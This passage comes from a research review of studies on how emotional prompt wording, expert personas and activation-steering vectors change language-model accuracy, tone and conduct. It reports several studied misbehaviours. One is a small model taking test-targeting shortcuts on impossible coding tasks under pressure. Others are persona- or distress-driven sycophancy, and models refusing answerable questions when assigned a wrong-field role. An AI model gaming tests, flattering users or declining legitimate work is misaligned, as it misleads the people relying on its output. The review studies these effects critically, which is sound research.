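|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4–82.6% | 79.3–81.3% | 87.8–89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.2–99.6% | 71.2–82.4% | 86.2–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2–99.2% | 89.4–90.7% | 87.7–90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84–92% | 60.5–73.0% | 85.3–88.3% |

The middle column contains the largest effects of tone on accuracy in any of these studies. GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower with threatening prompts than with neutral ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 10 points lower with flattering prompts. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning and that threats trigger safety checks, but they have no access to the models' internals and call the idea speculative.

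With step-by-step reasoning, the spread fell to 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and 3.0 for Flash Lite. Reasoning may make a model less sensitive to irrelevant wording, because writing out the problem puts more relevant text in its context before it chooses an answer. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because it also changed the added texts and dropped the longest insults and compliments. But Flash Lite's neutral score rose from 70.9% to 88.3% when the prompt included the instruction to reason, so that instruction seems far more useful than any of the tones.

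Tone had a larger effect on length. Flash Lite used an average of 1,222 tokens per answer after the neutral text and 2,195 after the polite one, about 80% more. Longer answers cost more for anyone who pays by the token, but courtesy may not be the cause. The polite text includes an instruction to evaluate the question "carefully", while the neutral one includes a request for a single letter. The rude text, which gave the shortest answers for three of the four models, includes the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text". A polite request for a short answer might shorten answers just as much.

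### Encouragement and flattery in return

Encouraging a model might make it flatter the user more, which would not be worth a small gain in accuracy. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*. They wrote 17 sentences, had the model write 415 more, and rated the intensity of the sentences from 1 to 10. They conclude that positive wording makes answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, though none of these three findings is secure.

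To measure accuracy, Patel and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. Their own encouraging sentences raised the score from 91% to 93%, and their joyful ones raised it from 91% to 92.6%. Angry sentences lowered it by 0.1 percentage points, and insecure ones had almost no effect. But the baselines, which contain no emotional sentence, vary between 89% and 93% across the comparisons, a range twice the size of the largest gain, and the researchers did no significance tests.

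The toxicity scores fell for all four emotions. With the model-written sentences, anger produced the largest fall, of 1.9%, while the reductions with the human-written sentences were around 0.1%. The measure is also a problem, because Patel and colleagues say they asked GPT-4o mini to rate "each prompt" with and without the emotional sentence. If they mean this literally, the scores measure the model's input, and adding a harmless sentence to a toxic passage could lower its rating without improving the model's behavior.

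The study measured sycophancy by asking for feedback on arguments, math solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini then compared its feedback with and without the emotional sentence and chose the more positive version. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Encouragement written by the model scored 0.62 for arguments, 0.73 for math and 0.61 for poems, which fits the conclusion. Encouragement written by people scored 0.53, 0.48 and 0.39, so it made the feedback on math and poems less positive. Sentences expressing insecurity, such as doubt that the model can solve the problem, had the most consistent effect. All six of their scores were below 0.5, and the model-written versions scored between 0.22 and 0.27.

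This measure reflects the tone of the feedback more than whether the model was sycophantic, because it doesn't account for whether the feedback was deserved. Praise for a good poem, for example, is positive but not sycophantic. Patel and colleagues also used one model to write most of the sentences, answer the requests and judge the answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They rated the intensity of every sentence, but their main tables average over intensity and so don't show whether stronger encouragement brings more flattery.

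*Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, graded answers to neutral, supportive and threatening prompts. According to its abstract, neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, while supportive and threatening ones made quality more variable. The grades combine accuracy with depth, creativity and quality of language, so they don't measure correctness alone. The finding still matters to a shop that sends hundreds of letters, because a few could be terrible even if the average is higher.

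### Distressed users and pressure to cut corners

In the shop's case, most of the emotion comes from customers, and the shop can't edit it out. Accuracy benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model treats an upset person.

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports a well-known experiment on how distressing text changes GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety in people. The experiment didn't measure accuracy or conduct. The questionnaire has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", which the model rated from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no added text. When a 300-word story of a traumatic experience came before each statement, the average score rose to 67.8, which counts as high anxiety in a person. Adding a relaxation exercise after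 the story lowered it to 44.4. Neutral texts raised the score less than the trauma stories did and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

The effect is large, but it is an effect on what GPT-4 writes about itself. After a first-person account of an ambush, "Very much so" is a likely continuation of "I am tense", regardless of what else has changed in the model. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor and cite earlier work in which anxious prompts increased bias. They hoped that relaxation texts would reduce such bias, but their experiment did not measure it, so the relaxed GPT-4 may have behaved no better than the anxious one.

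*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* suggests that the same worry may make one newer model warmer and another cooler. Patients with an aneurysm, a weak spot in a brain artery, worried either that it would burst or about the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro Thinking opened with empathy in 85% of replies to the first worry and 40% of replies to the second. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 28% and 48%. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy in either case and kept its answers to about 98 words.

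A user's distress can also change what a model endorses. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), six commercial models responded to users who were about to make a premature decision. The average endorsement score was 18.6 in a neutral context and 31.5 when the user was distressed, a clear difference over 324 conversations. A third condition, meant partly to check whether longer conversations explained the increase, didn't differ significantly from the neutral one. The study has only three scenarios, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other decisions. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether the shop's model grants refunds more readily to customers who sound desperate.

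Pressure on a model to get a result might also make it cheat. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four impossible coding tasks, such as finding the largest number in any list without looking through it. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. Usman then searched its final reply for phrases that suggest a shortcut, such as "visible tests". These phrases appeared in 11 of 20 runs after the message labeled "pressure" and in none after the one labeled "calm".

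The pressure message, however, says that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", while the calm message asks for the most truthful answer, so the model may simply have followed instructions. The message meant to shame the model, which said that it had already failed and that others had managed without trouble, produced no shortcut phrases in 20 runs, while the urgent message produced three. Usman similarly concludes that explicit permission encourages shortcuts more than stress does. A real test of pressure would hold the permission constant and change only the emotion, ideally in a long task with tools, where a model has more opportunities to cut corners than in a three-turn conversation.

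### Why the results disagree

Small tests of emotional wording disagree partly by chance. The forum post *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety* compares nine short additions to prompts on six open models and recommends "take a deep breath" as the most reliable. That phrase improved scores on TruthfulQA by 2.4%, but the typical standard error on that benchmark was 4.0%. On GPQA, all nine additions lowered the score, by between 1.2% and 6.8%, with a typical standard error of 8.6%. Because these changes are smaller than the standard errors, a different addition could easily come out best in a second run.

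Studies also use labels such as "rude" and "supportive" for very different sentences. Dobariya and Kumar's first paper contrasts its results with those of Yin and colleagues (2024), who found that very rude prompts led to more errors from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rudest prompt in Yin and colleagues' study called the model a "scumbag", while Dobariya and Kumar's called it a "poor creature". On Yin and colleagues' other prompts, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed between 57% and 60%, with no steady trend from rude to polite.

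Sensitivity to tone also varies between models. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes Llama as more sensitive than DeepSeek. Newer models seem less sensitive overall, but release date isn't a reliable guide. In Dobariya and Kumar's larger test, GPT-5-nano was far more sensitive than the older GPT-4o, perhaps because it is a small model built to be cheap.

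The difficulty of the task can affect whether an effect is visible. GPT-5-nano got more than 99% of the 50 questions right in every tone, which left almost no room for a difference, but its accuracy varied by 11 points on the harder set. The subject may matter too. Zhao and colleagues found the widest variation on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, where a remark about feelings could seem relevant to the question. Even there, no emotion helped consistently.

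They suspected that different questions benefit from different emotions, so they trained a small network to choose one of the six for each question. On questions the network hadn't seen, its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks, and often better. This is a fairer test than picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing the scores. But it doesn't show that emotion caused the gains, since a network choosing among six neutral sentences might do equally well.

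Distraction is the best explanation for the losses in accuracy. It accounts for the Gemini models that answered the email, for the similar effects of praise and threats in *Sticks and Stones*, and for the earlier finding that a purring cat lowered ChatGPT's scores almost as much as a crying baby. It would also explain why the longest insults and compliments lowered small models' accuracy the most. It doesn't explain why models endorsed more of what distressed users wanted, because a user's distress is part of the situation the model has to respond to.

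## Giving the model an expert persona to get better answers

Telling a model that it is an expert rarely makes it more accurate on questions with known answers, and in some tests it lowered accuracy by several points. In longer, open-ended answers, an expert persona tends to add specialist detail, but it can also make the answers harder to read and cause them to follow the user's instructions less closely.

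### How people write expert personas

An expert persona is an instruction that gives the model a field of expertise, usually in one sentence such as "You are a lawyer" but sometimes in a whole paragraph. A variant describes the reader instead, as in "You are talking to a lawyer." In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested both a label of about five tokens, "You are a mathematician", and a version of about 150 tokens that lists branches of mathematics and warns against sign errors. The long version consists partly of plain instructions, since a request to check every calculation would make sense without any role.

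Developers' guides have helped to spread the practice. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, notes that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles such as "math teacher" or "tax expert". Anthropic says it recommends roles to shape behavior and tone, but many users hope a role will make the model more knowledgeable. The shop, for example, might write "You are an expert in consumer law" in the hope that its model will decide more refund cases correctly.

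A one-sentence expert role adds little to a prompt. Telling a model that it is a lawyer might reduce legal mistakes, because models tend to continue a text in character. But developers already train the default Assistant for accuracy, and a question about a contract already makes clear that the subject is law.

### Early gains on math and word puzzles

The best-known early success came from Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They told ChatGPT that it was, for example, an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. For a task about coin flips, they told it that it was the coin. They then sampled several replies in which ChatGPT accepted the role, picked the most convincing one and placed the exchange before every question.

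Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 reasoning benchmarks. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words.

Kong and colleagues say the role improved results by prompting ChatGPT to work step by step. On the letter puzzle, ChatGPT had been answering straight away, and adding "Let's think step by step" also raised its score, to 53.2%, though the role raised it more. The results for other roles support this explanation. On AQuA, ChatGPT scored 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer, and 60.2% as a mathematician, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the role's mathematical expertise.

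The math teacher did better than all of them, but its lead is doubtful. Part of that lead, a rise from 61.4% to 63.8%, appeared when Kong and colleagues added one sentence to the scripted reply: "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" It's hard to see how that sentence would help with algebra, and a difference of this size could easily be luck.

Many current models work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so a role that helps only by triggering this should help them less. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of a later Wharton study of personas, told Knowledge at Wharton that people assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

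### 162 roles and 2,410 factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tried a far wider range of roles on factual questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They used 112 occupations, from surgeon to shoemaker, and 50 other roles such as mother, boss and best friend. The 2,410 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and covered 26 subjects, including law, medicine and physics.

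Each role appeared in four wordings: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and the same two sentences beginning with "Imagine". The nine open models came from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues based most of their analysis on six models and used the other three to check whether size mattered.

To separate the effect of a role from differences between models, they fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

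accuracy = β₀ + β_role + u_model + error

Here β₀ is the average accuracy without a role, β_role is the gain or loss from a particular role, and u_model accounts for differences in overall accuracy between models. If the lawyer role generally improved accuracy, β_lawyer would be clearly above zero.

None of the 162 roles did significantly better than using no role, even though chance alone could have made about four appear better. Some roles, such as "ecologist" with Mistral, did significantly worse. With Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, no role made a significant difference.

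Matching the role to the subject helped only slightly. The coefficient for a matching role was 0.004, or about four more correct answers per thousand questions than with a role from another field. Describing the user worked slightly better than describing the model, and its effect can be larger elsewhere. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that accuracy on a set of biomedical research questions fell by up to 55% of its original level when the prompt described a user from an unrelated field.

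Zheng and colleagues told the chat models to reply with only the number of the chosen option, which made scoring easy but prevented the models from writing out their reasoning. Role-play seems to have helped ChatGPT by prompting that kind of written reasoning, so the two studies are compatible. A role may once have prompted a model to reason, but there is no sign in Zheng and colleagues' results that it improved the model's recall of facts.

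### Why nobody could predict the best role

Zheng and colleagues also tested choosing the best of the 162 roles separately for each question. Accuracy rose significantly for all four models. The choice relied on knowing the correct answers, though, so the gain doesn't show that anyone could choose roles this well without them.

Choosing the best role for each question has the same problem as choosing the best of the eleven emotional prompts, but with 162 attempts per question. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. The answers given under different roles aren't random, and most of them agree, but on questions where the model's answer varies, at least one of the 162 will usually be correct.

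A fair test is to choose the role without seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues used 70% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. They tried several strategies:

- using the role that did best on the training questions
- using the role whose prompt was most similar to the question
- training a small language model to recognize the question's subject, then using the best role from that field
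- training another small model to predict directly which roles would lead to the right answer.

Most of these strategies did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The subject classifier identified the right field for 78.1% of the test questions, so misclassification wasn't the main problem. Even knowing the right field gave little help in choosing a role. The effect of a role on a single question looks about as arbitrary as the effect of adding a space to the prompt.

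### Names and favorite colors

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, first proposing three criteria for what a persona should do.

- Expertise advantage means that an expert persona should do at least as well as no persona. They subtract the score without a persona from the expert's score, and the result shouldn't be negative.
- Robustness means that irrelevant details shouldn't matter. They take the lowest-scoring of several irrelevant personas and subtract the score without a persona, and the result should be zero.
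- Fidelity means that relevant attributes should have the expected effect, so that a persona with a college education beats one with only primary school. They measure it by comparing the expected ranking of personas with the actual one.

Kendall's τ measures fidelity. It is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the expected order, from worst to best, is an expert in math, an expert in geometry and an expert in circles. If the circle expert does best but the math expert beats the geometry expert, two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

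They tested nine open models on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions in total. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". For others, a model read each question and wrote three personas to suit it. One example it received paired the question "What do elephants think of humans?" with experts in biology, zoology and elephants.

Expert personas met the first criterion on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, including tasks where they made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B gave the best results, with real gains on 37% of tasks when given a moderately specialized expert persona. With the most specialized personas, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

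On average, the fixed expert personas gave no significant gain, while the more specialized personas written for each question gave a small one. The specialized personas contain information that "You are an expert in physics" does not. For a question about two colliding carts, the persona might be an expert in elastic collisions, which hints at how to solve the problem. A prompt can give the same hint without a persona.

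The models did much worse on robustness. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave them irrelevant details such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", scores fell significantly on many tasks, in the worst case by almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were not more robust. The share of tasks affected ranged from 14% for one of the smallest models to 59% for Llama-3.1-70B.

These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical name because they use the worst of twelve names or six colors, and one of them will usually score low by chance. But a separate regression on all the names and colors also found a significant average drop, so chance can't explain the whole effect. This matters in practice because companies often name their chatbots. The shop should test its prompt with and without a name.

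The average effects on fidelity were in the expected direction but small. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and each step up in specialization raised it by 0.8. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added only 0.2.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore attributes irrelevant to the task. This and two related methods made the two largest models more robust but generally made the smaller models worse.

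### Experts, wrong experts and toddlers

The Wharton group that tested tips and threats published a study of personas in December 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers gave six language models nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 similarly demanding ones, covering science, engineering and law. They compared prompts with no persona to prompts that told the model to be an expert in the right field, an expert in the wrong field, or someone with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a child.

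Expert personas usually did not improve accuracy over asking the question without a persona. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Matching the expert to the subject, such as using a "physics expert" for a physics question, made little difference. Experts in the wrong field sometimes did worse than no persona, and a toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

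Hu and colleagues found larger losses, again on MMLU. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the five-token label and 66.3% with the long description. Instead of having the model write a response, they took whichever of A, B, C and D it rated most probable as the next token, so badly formatted answers can't explain the loss.

Hu and colleagues' most dramatic result is probably due to a technical fault. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B personas matched to each subject area, its score fell from 68.4% to 46.3%, mostly because its social science score dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% or so expected from blind guessing. The persona for the social sciences was a general "helpful assistant", which lowered the score for miscellaneous subjects by only 6 points. It is hard to believe that the same persona would do so much more damage in the social sciences.

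### Where an expert persona helps

Hu and colleagues argue that expert personas make models worse at recalling facts but improve qualities learned in post-training, such as style, format and the refusal of harmful requests. Their evidence on refusals is the strongest. With a "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of jailbreak attempts, up from 53.2%, which is 14 more refusals out of 79 prompts. However, the persona's text includes an ordinary instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which may explain some of the increase. The higher refusal rate for harmful requests also doesn't show whether the model started refusing harmless ones.

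The evidence on style and format is weaker. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, where another model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues report gains in five categories, the largest being 0.65 points for extracting information from text. Each category has only ten questions, so one much better answer could produce most of a gain that size. The results also vary between models. With Mistral-7B, matched expert personas lowered the score in all eight categories, including writing (from 8.05 to 7.45) and role-play (from 8.60 to 7.05), where they should have helped most.

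The researchers then trained models to use personas selectively. Each model answered practice questions with and without an expert persona and judged which answer was better. Hu and colleagues used the results to train a small add-on that imitates the persona answers the model preferred, and a switch that turns it on or off for each question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions but over 70% of safety prompts. The model's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, and its MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 7.56 to 7.76. So although nobody could predict which role would suit a particular factual question, the type of task does seem to give some idea of whether a persona will help.

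*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers only open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 of them on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It had no role in one condition and a generic role, such as "You are an expert economist", in another. In a third, a search program shortlisted suitable roles from a set of 38 detailed ones, and a second model picked one for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

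| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Role picked for the question | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

The averages are almost identical, but answers with a role showed more expertise and were less clear. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Xiao and colleagues wrote the 38 roles to encourage professional terminology, which probably explains some of the lost clarity. The answers were also longer with these roles, and a grader may mistake length for depth.

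Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the question. When people wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, answers with a role scored slightly higher, averaging 4.403 with the picked role and 4.376 without one. When people wanted an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, answers without a role scored higher, at 4.435 to 4.319. A customer with a broken kettle wants something closer to advice, but would still prefer plain words.

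### More detail and more broken instructions

Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an old model, on questions they wrote for the experiment. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used newer models and requests from real conversations in which the user had assigned the model a role. They made two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same checkable rules to both, such as a fixed number of sentences or a list of forbidden words. They then continued each conversation with a simulated user.

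Expert depth rose by about 8 to 20 points on a 100-point scale for six of the eight models. The four Qwen3.5 models gained the most, and GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points. Llama-3.3-70B gained only 1.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve at all. A language model graded the answers, but three people who graded a sample largely agreed with it on this measure. The gain remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length.

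All eight models broke more of the rules when they were given a role. The share of prompts on which a model followed every rule fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Compliance fell most for rules about what could appear in the body of the answer, and less for rules about its outer structure. Adjusting for answer length left the effect almost unchanged, so longer answers weren't the reason.

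This finding by Ji and colleagues conflicts with Hu and colleagues' claim that expert personas help a model follow a required format. Ji and colleagues have the better evidence, because they used a program to check directly whether the model followed each rule, whereas Hu and colleagues inferred the benefit from overall grades. If the shop's letters must stay under 150 words and never promise a delivery date, the shop should check whether adding a role makes the model break those limits.

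Answers given with a persona also tended to contain more unsupported details, such as statistics or the names of institutions. This effect was small and disappeared after adjusting for length, so it probably occurred because the models wrote more. The unsupported details can still mislead readers, since an invented statistic is more convincing in an answer that sounds like an expert's.

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues compared assigning a role with simply asking for specialist detail, which might add the same depth with fewer side effects. Their results therefore show that roles can add depth, but not that a role is the best way to get it.

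### Whether a role changes only style

Giving a model a role almost certainly adds no knowledge. Calling it a football historian, for example, doesn't tell it who won a World Cup played after its training ended. But a role can change the substance of an answer, so a common explanation for all these results, that roles change only style and emphasis, is too narrow.

In one example from Ji and colleagues, a user asked for Python code to predict and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic method for making predictions from data. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model chose techniques suited to the problem. It also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury, which is useful medical information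 that the first answer lacked. The role doesn't mention fluids, so the model must have learned this in training, and the role made it more likely to come up. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a large effect, so most answers probably changed less.

A persona can also affect accuracy by changing what the model emphasizes. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical language models whether patients should stay home, see a regular doctor or go to an emergency department. Telling a model it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency-department cases, all of which involved a suspected stroke or a similar attack. The same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points on routine cases.

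A role that merely made the models more likely to answer "emergency" would produce both results, because it would raise accuracy on suspected strokes and lower it on sore throats. Testing only cases like the suspected strokes would have made medical personas appear to work very well. This is a good reason to test a persona on the same mix of cases that the model will face in use.

Roles also seem better at lowering accuracy than at raising it. The toddler in the Wharton study, the personas with little education in *Principled Personas* and Kong and colleagues' "math rookie", which scored 45.3% on AQuA, all did worse than more capable characters. The model still had the knowledge, but a wrong answer is a natural continuation for a character who wouldn't know the right one. Playing an expert can't similarly give the model knowledge it lacks.

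Refusals are the plainest example of a role keeping a model from using what it knows. Knowledge at Wharton reports that models in the Wharton study sometimes declined to answer when given a role in the wrong field, on the grounds that they lacked the expertise. In some cases this happened in more than 10 of 25 attempts. If the scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer, this could account for part of the accuracy that mismatched experts lost. In the shop, a model told that it is a kettle technician might explain the crack well but decline to say who pays when a courier drops the box.

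## Building an emotion direction inside the model and steering with it

To steer a model, an engineer adds a vector to its activations. Engineers usually compute this vector by averaging the model's activations over emotional texts and subtracting the average over neutral texts. Adding it at moderate strength changes the tone of the model's writing. It can also change how readily the model agrees with users and how often it refuses harmless requests.

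*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, by Sun and colleagues, covers the whole procedure, from labeled texts to side effects. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and repeated parts of the work on two Qwen3 models.

### Averaging activations over labeled comments

Sun and colleagues started with GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labeled as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions. They report 211,225 samples, but Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, describe GoEmotions as 58,009 comments with three or five raters each, so the larger figure is probably the number of individual ratings. Sun and colleagues kept only the samples with exactly one emotion.

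They ran each comment through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token, at every layer. By the last token, attention has had the chance to bring in information from the whole comment. For each emotion e and each layer, they then computed

v_e = (average of h over comments labeled e) − (average of h over neutral comments)

where h is the saved vector. The subtraction removes what emotional and neutral comments have in common, such as being short and informal. If h had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for angry comments and (2, 2) for neutral ones, the anger vector would be (1, −1). Adding it would move the model from its typical state after a neutral comment to its typical state after an angry one.

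An engineer could steer directly with one of the 27 vectors, but GoEmotions has no label for calm, so the shop would have to use a similar one, such as relief. Sun and colleagues instead used the 27 vectors to find two general axes, one for valence and one for arousal.

### Turning 27 vectors into two axes

Placing the axes required scores for each emotion's valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). These scores came from the model itself, averaged over its answers to three differently worded prompts. On a scale from −1 to +1, Llama rated excitement 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, and relief 0.67 for valence and 0.00 for arousal.

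The next step is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which the 27 vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most after that, and so on. Keeping the first k directions reduces each emotion vector from thousands of numbers to k scores. Ridge regression then looks for the mix of components that best predicts the ratings. For valence, it chooses the weights β that minimize

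‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z is the table of scores, with one row per emotion, and y lists the 27 valence ratings with their average subtracted. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights with strength λ. With only 27 emotions, a regression using thousands of numbers could match any ratings perfectly, even random ones. Using fewer components and smaller weights makes such a false fit less likely.

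Combining the components in the proportions given by β produces a direction in the model's activation space:

w_V = Uβ

The columns of U are the k component directions. Sun and colleagues scaled w_V to length 1, found the arousal axis w_A in the same way, and made the two axes perpendicular so that a push along one would not also be a push along the other.

On Llama, the emotions' positions on the axes correlate with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures are inflated because the regression placed the axes using the same 27 ratings. As a harder test, the researchers projected the model's vectors for 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the results with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's arousal ratings (0.23²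 ≈ 0.05).

Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. Using too few emotions may also have weakened the arousal axis. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Gemma 2 27B, a model without post-training. The second principal component of these vectors correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67 without any regression. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell did not test steering, so nobody knows whether an arousal axis built from more emotions would control text better.

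The 27 emotions also include very few calm ones. Llama rated only sadness (−0.60) and disappointment (−0.47) below zero on arousal. The low end of the axis therefore depends heavily on unpleasant emotions, which is awkward for a shop that wants to sound calm and friendly.

### Adding an axis back while the model writes

Steering then uses the formula from the start of the report, with one of the axes as the vector:

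h ← h + αw

Sun and colleagues applied the push at every layer, using that layer's own axis, and at every token position. If the shop did this, the push would affect how the model processes the customer's complaint as well as how it writes the reply.

They tested steering strengths up to 0.45 on 130 mostly neutral prompts, such as "Describe someone opening a letter." A separate model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for valence and arousal. At full strength, steering toward pleasant raised the valence score by 0.75, and toward unpleasant lowered it by 0.73. Steering toward higher arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but steering toward lower arousal, which the shop would rely on, reduced it by only 0.16.

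Steering toward pleasant also raised arousal by 0.49, about as much as steering for arousal did. A shop that steered only toward pleasant could easily get the gushing letter it was trying to avoid. Very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal. Choi and Weber mapped emotions in two open models and found roughly a V shape, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms.

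Calming text down may be difficult in general. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports that it was easy to steer prose from a calm passage into a storm and harder to steer it back. These were literal storms rather than moods, so this is only a loose parallel.

The tone scores have two weaknesses. Software assigned them, and no human readers checked them. They also come from the highest steering strength, at which many replies to other prompts became incoherent.

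### Choosing the texts

The emotional and neutral texts should differ as little as possible except in emotion. If angry Reddit comments are about politics more often than neutral ones, the anger vector will also partly represent politics, and the steered model may start bringing it up.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, avoided this problem by using neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions, which kept the content largely the same. Hollowell followed the method Anthropic used for Claude, in which a model writes stories about the same 100 topics for every emotion. The method also removes the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues, since those probably have little to do with emotion.

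Emotion words are another possible confound. A vector built from comments like "I'm furious" might represent the word more than the feeling, and the steered model might then name the emotion without sounding as if it felt it. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this with 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with a photo and a small urn at one place. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish these scenes from neutral ones using the activations of six models. When identifying which of eight emotions a text expressed, it did 1% to 7% worse on these scenes than on texts that contained emotion words. Emotion words therefore seem to account for only a small part of what the models represent, though Keeman did not test the GoEmotions vectors themselves.

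The choice of texts matters most for arousal. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then extracted vectors from both models using both sets. The vectors captured valence well in every case. For arousal, the correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model the vectors came from. An engineer who gets a poor arousal axis should therefore try different texts before concluding that the model doesn't represent arousal.

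### Choosing the layer and token position

A vector from the wrong layer may barely distinguish one emotion from another. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a 24-layer model, the average similarity between 20 emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, so steering toward calm there would be almost the same as steering toward anger. The average was 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24.

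The middle of the network is a reasonable place to start, but models differ. Van der Ben and colleagues found that in Gemma-4-E4B, valence was clearest at layer 16 of 42 and faded in later layers. In Apertus-8B, it was almost undetectable in the first half of the network and became strong only around layer 21 of 32. The direction that represented valence also changed from layer to layer, so a vector from one layer may not work at another. Negative and positive valence may also be represented at different depths. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) traces negative valence to early layers and positive valence to middle and late ones.

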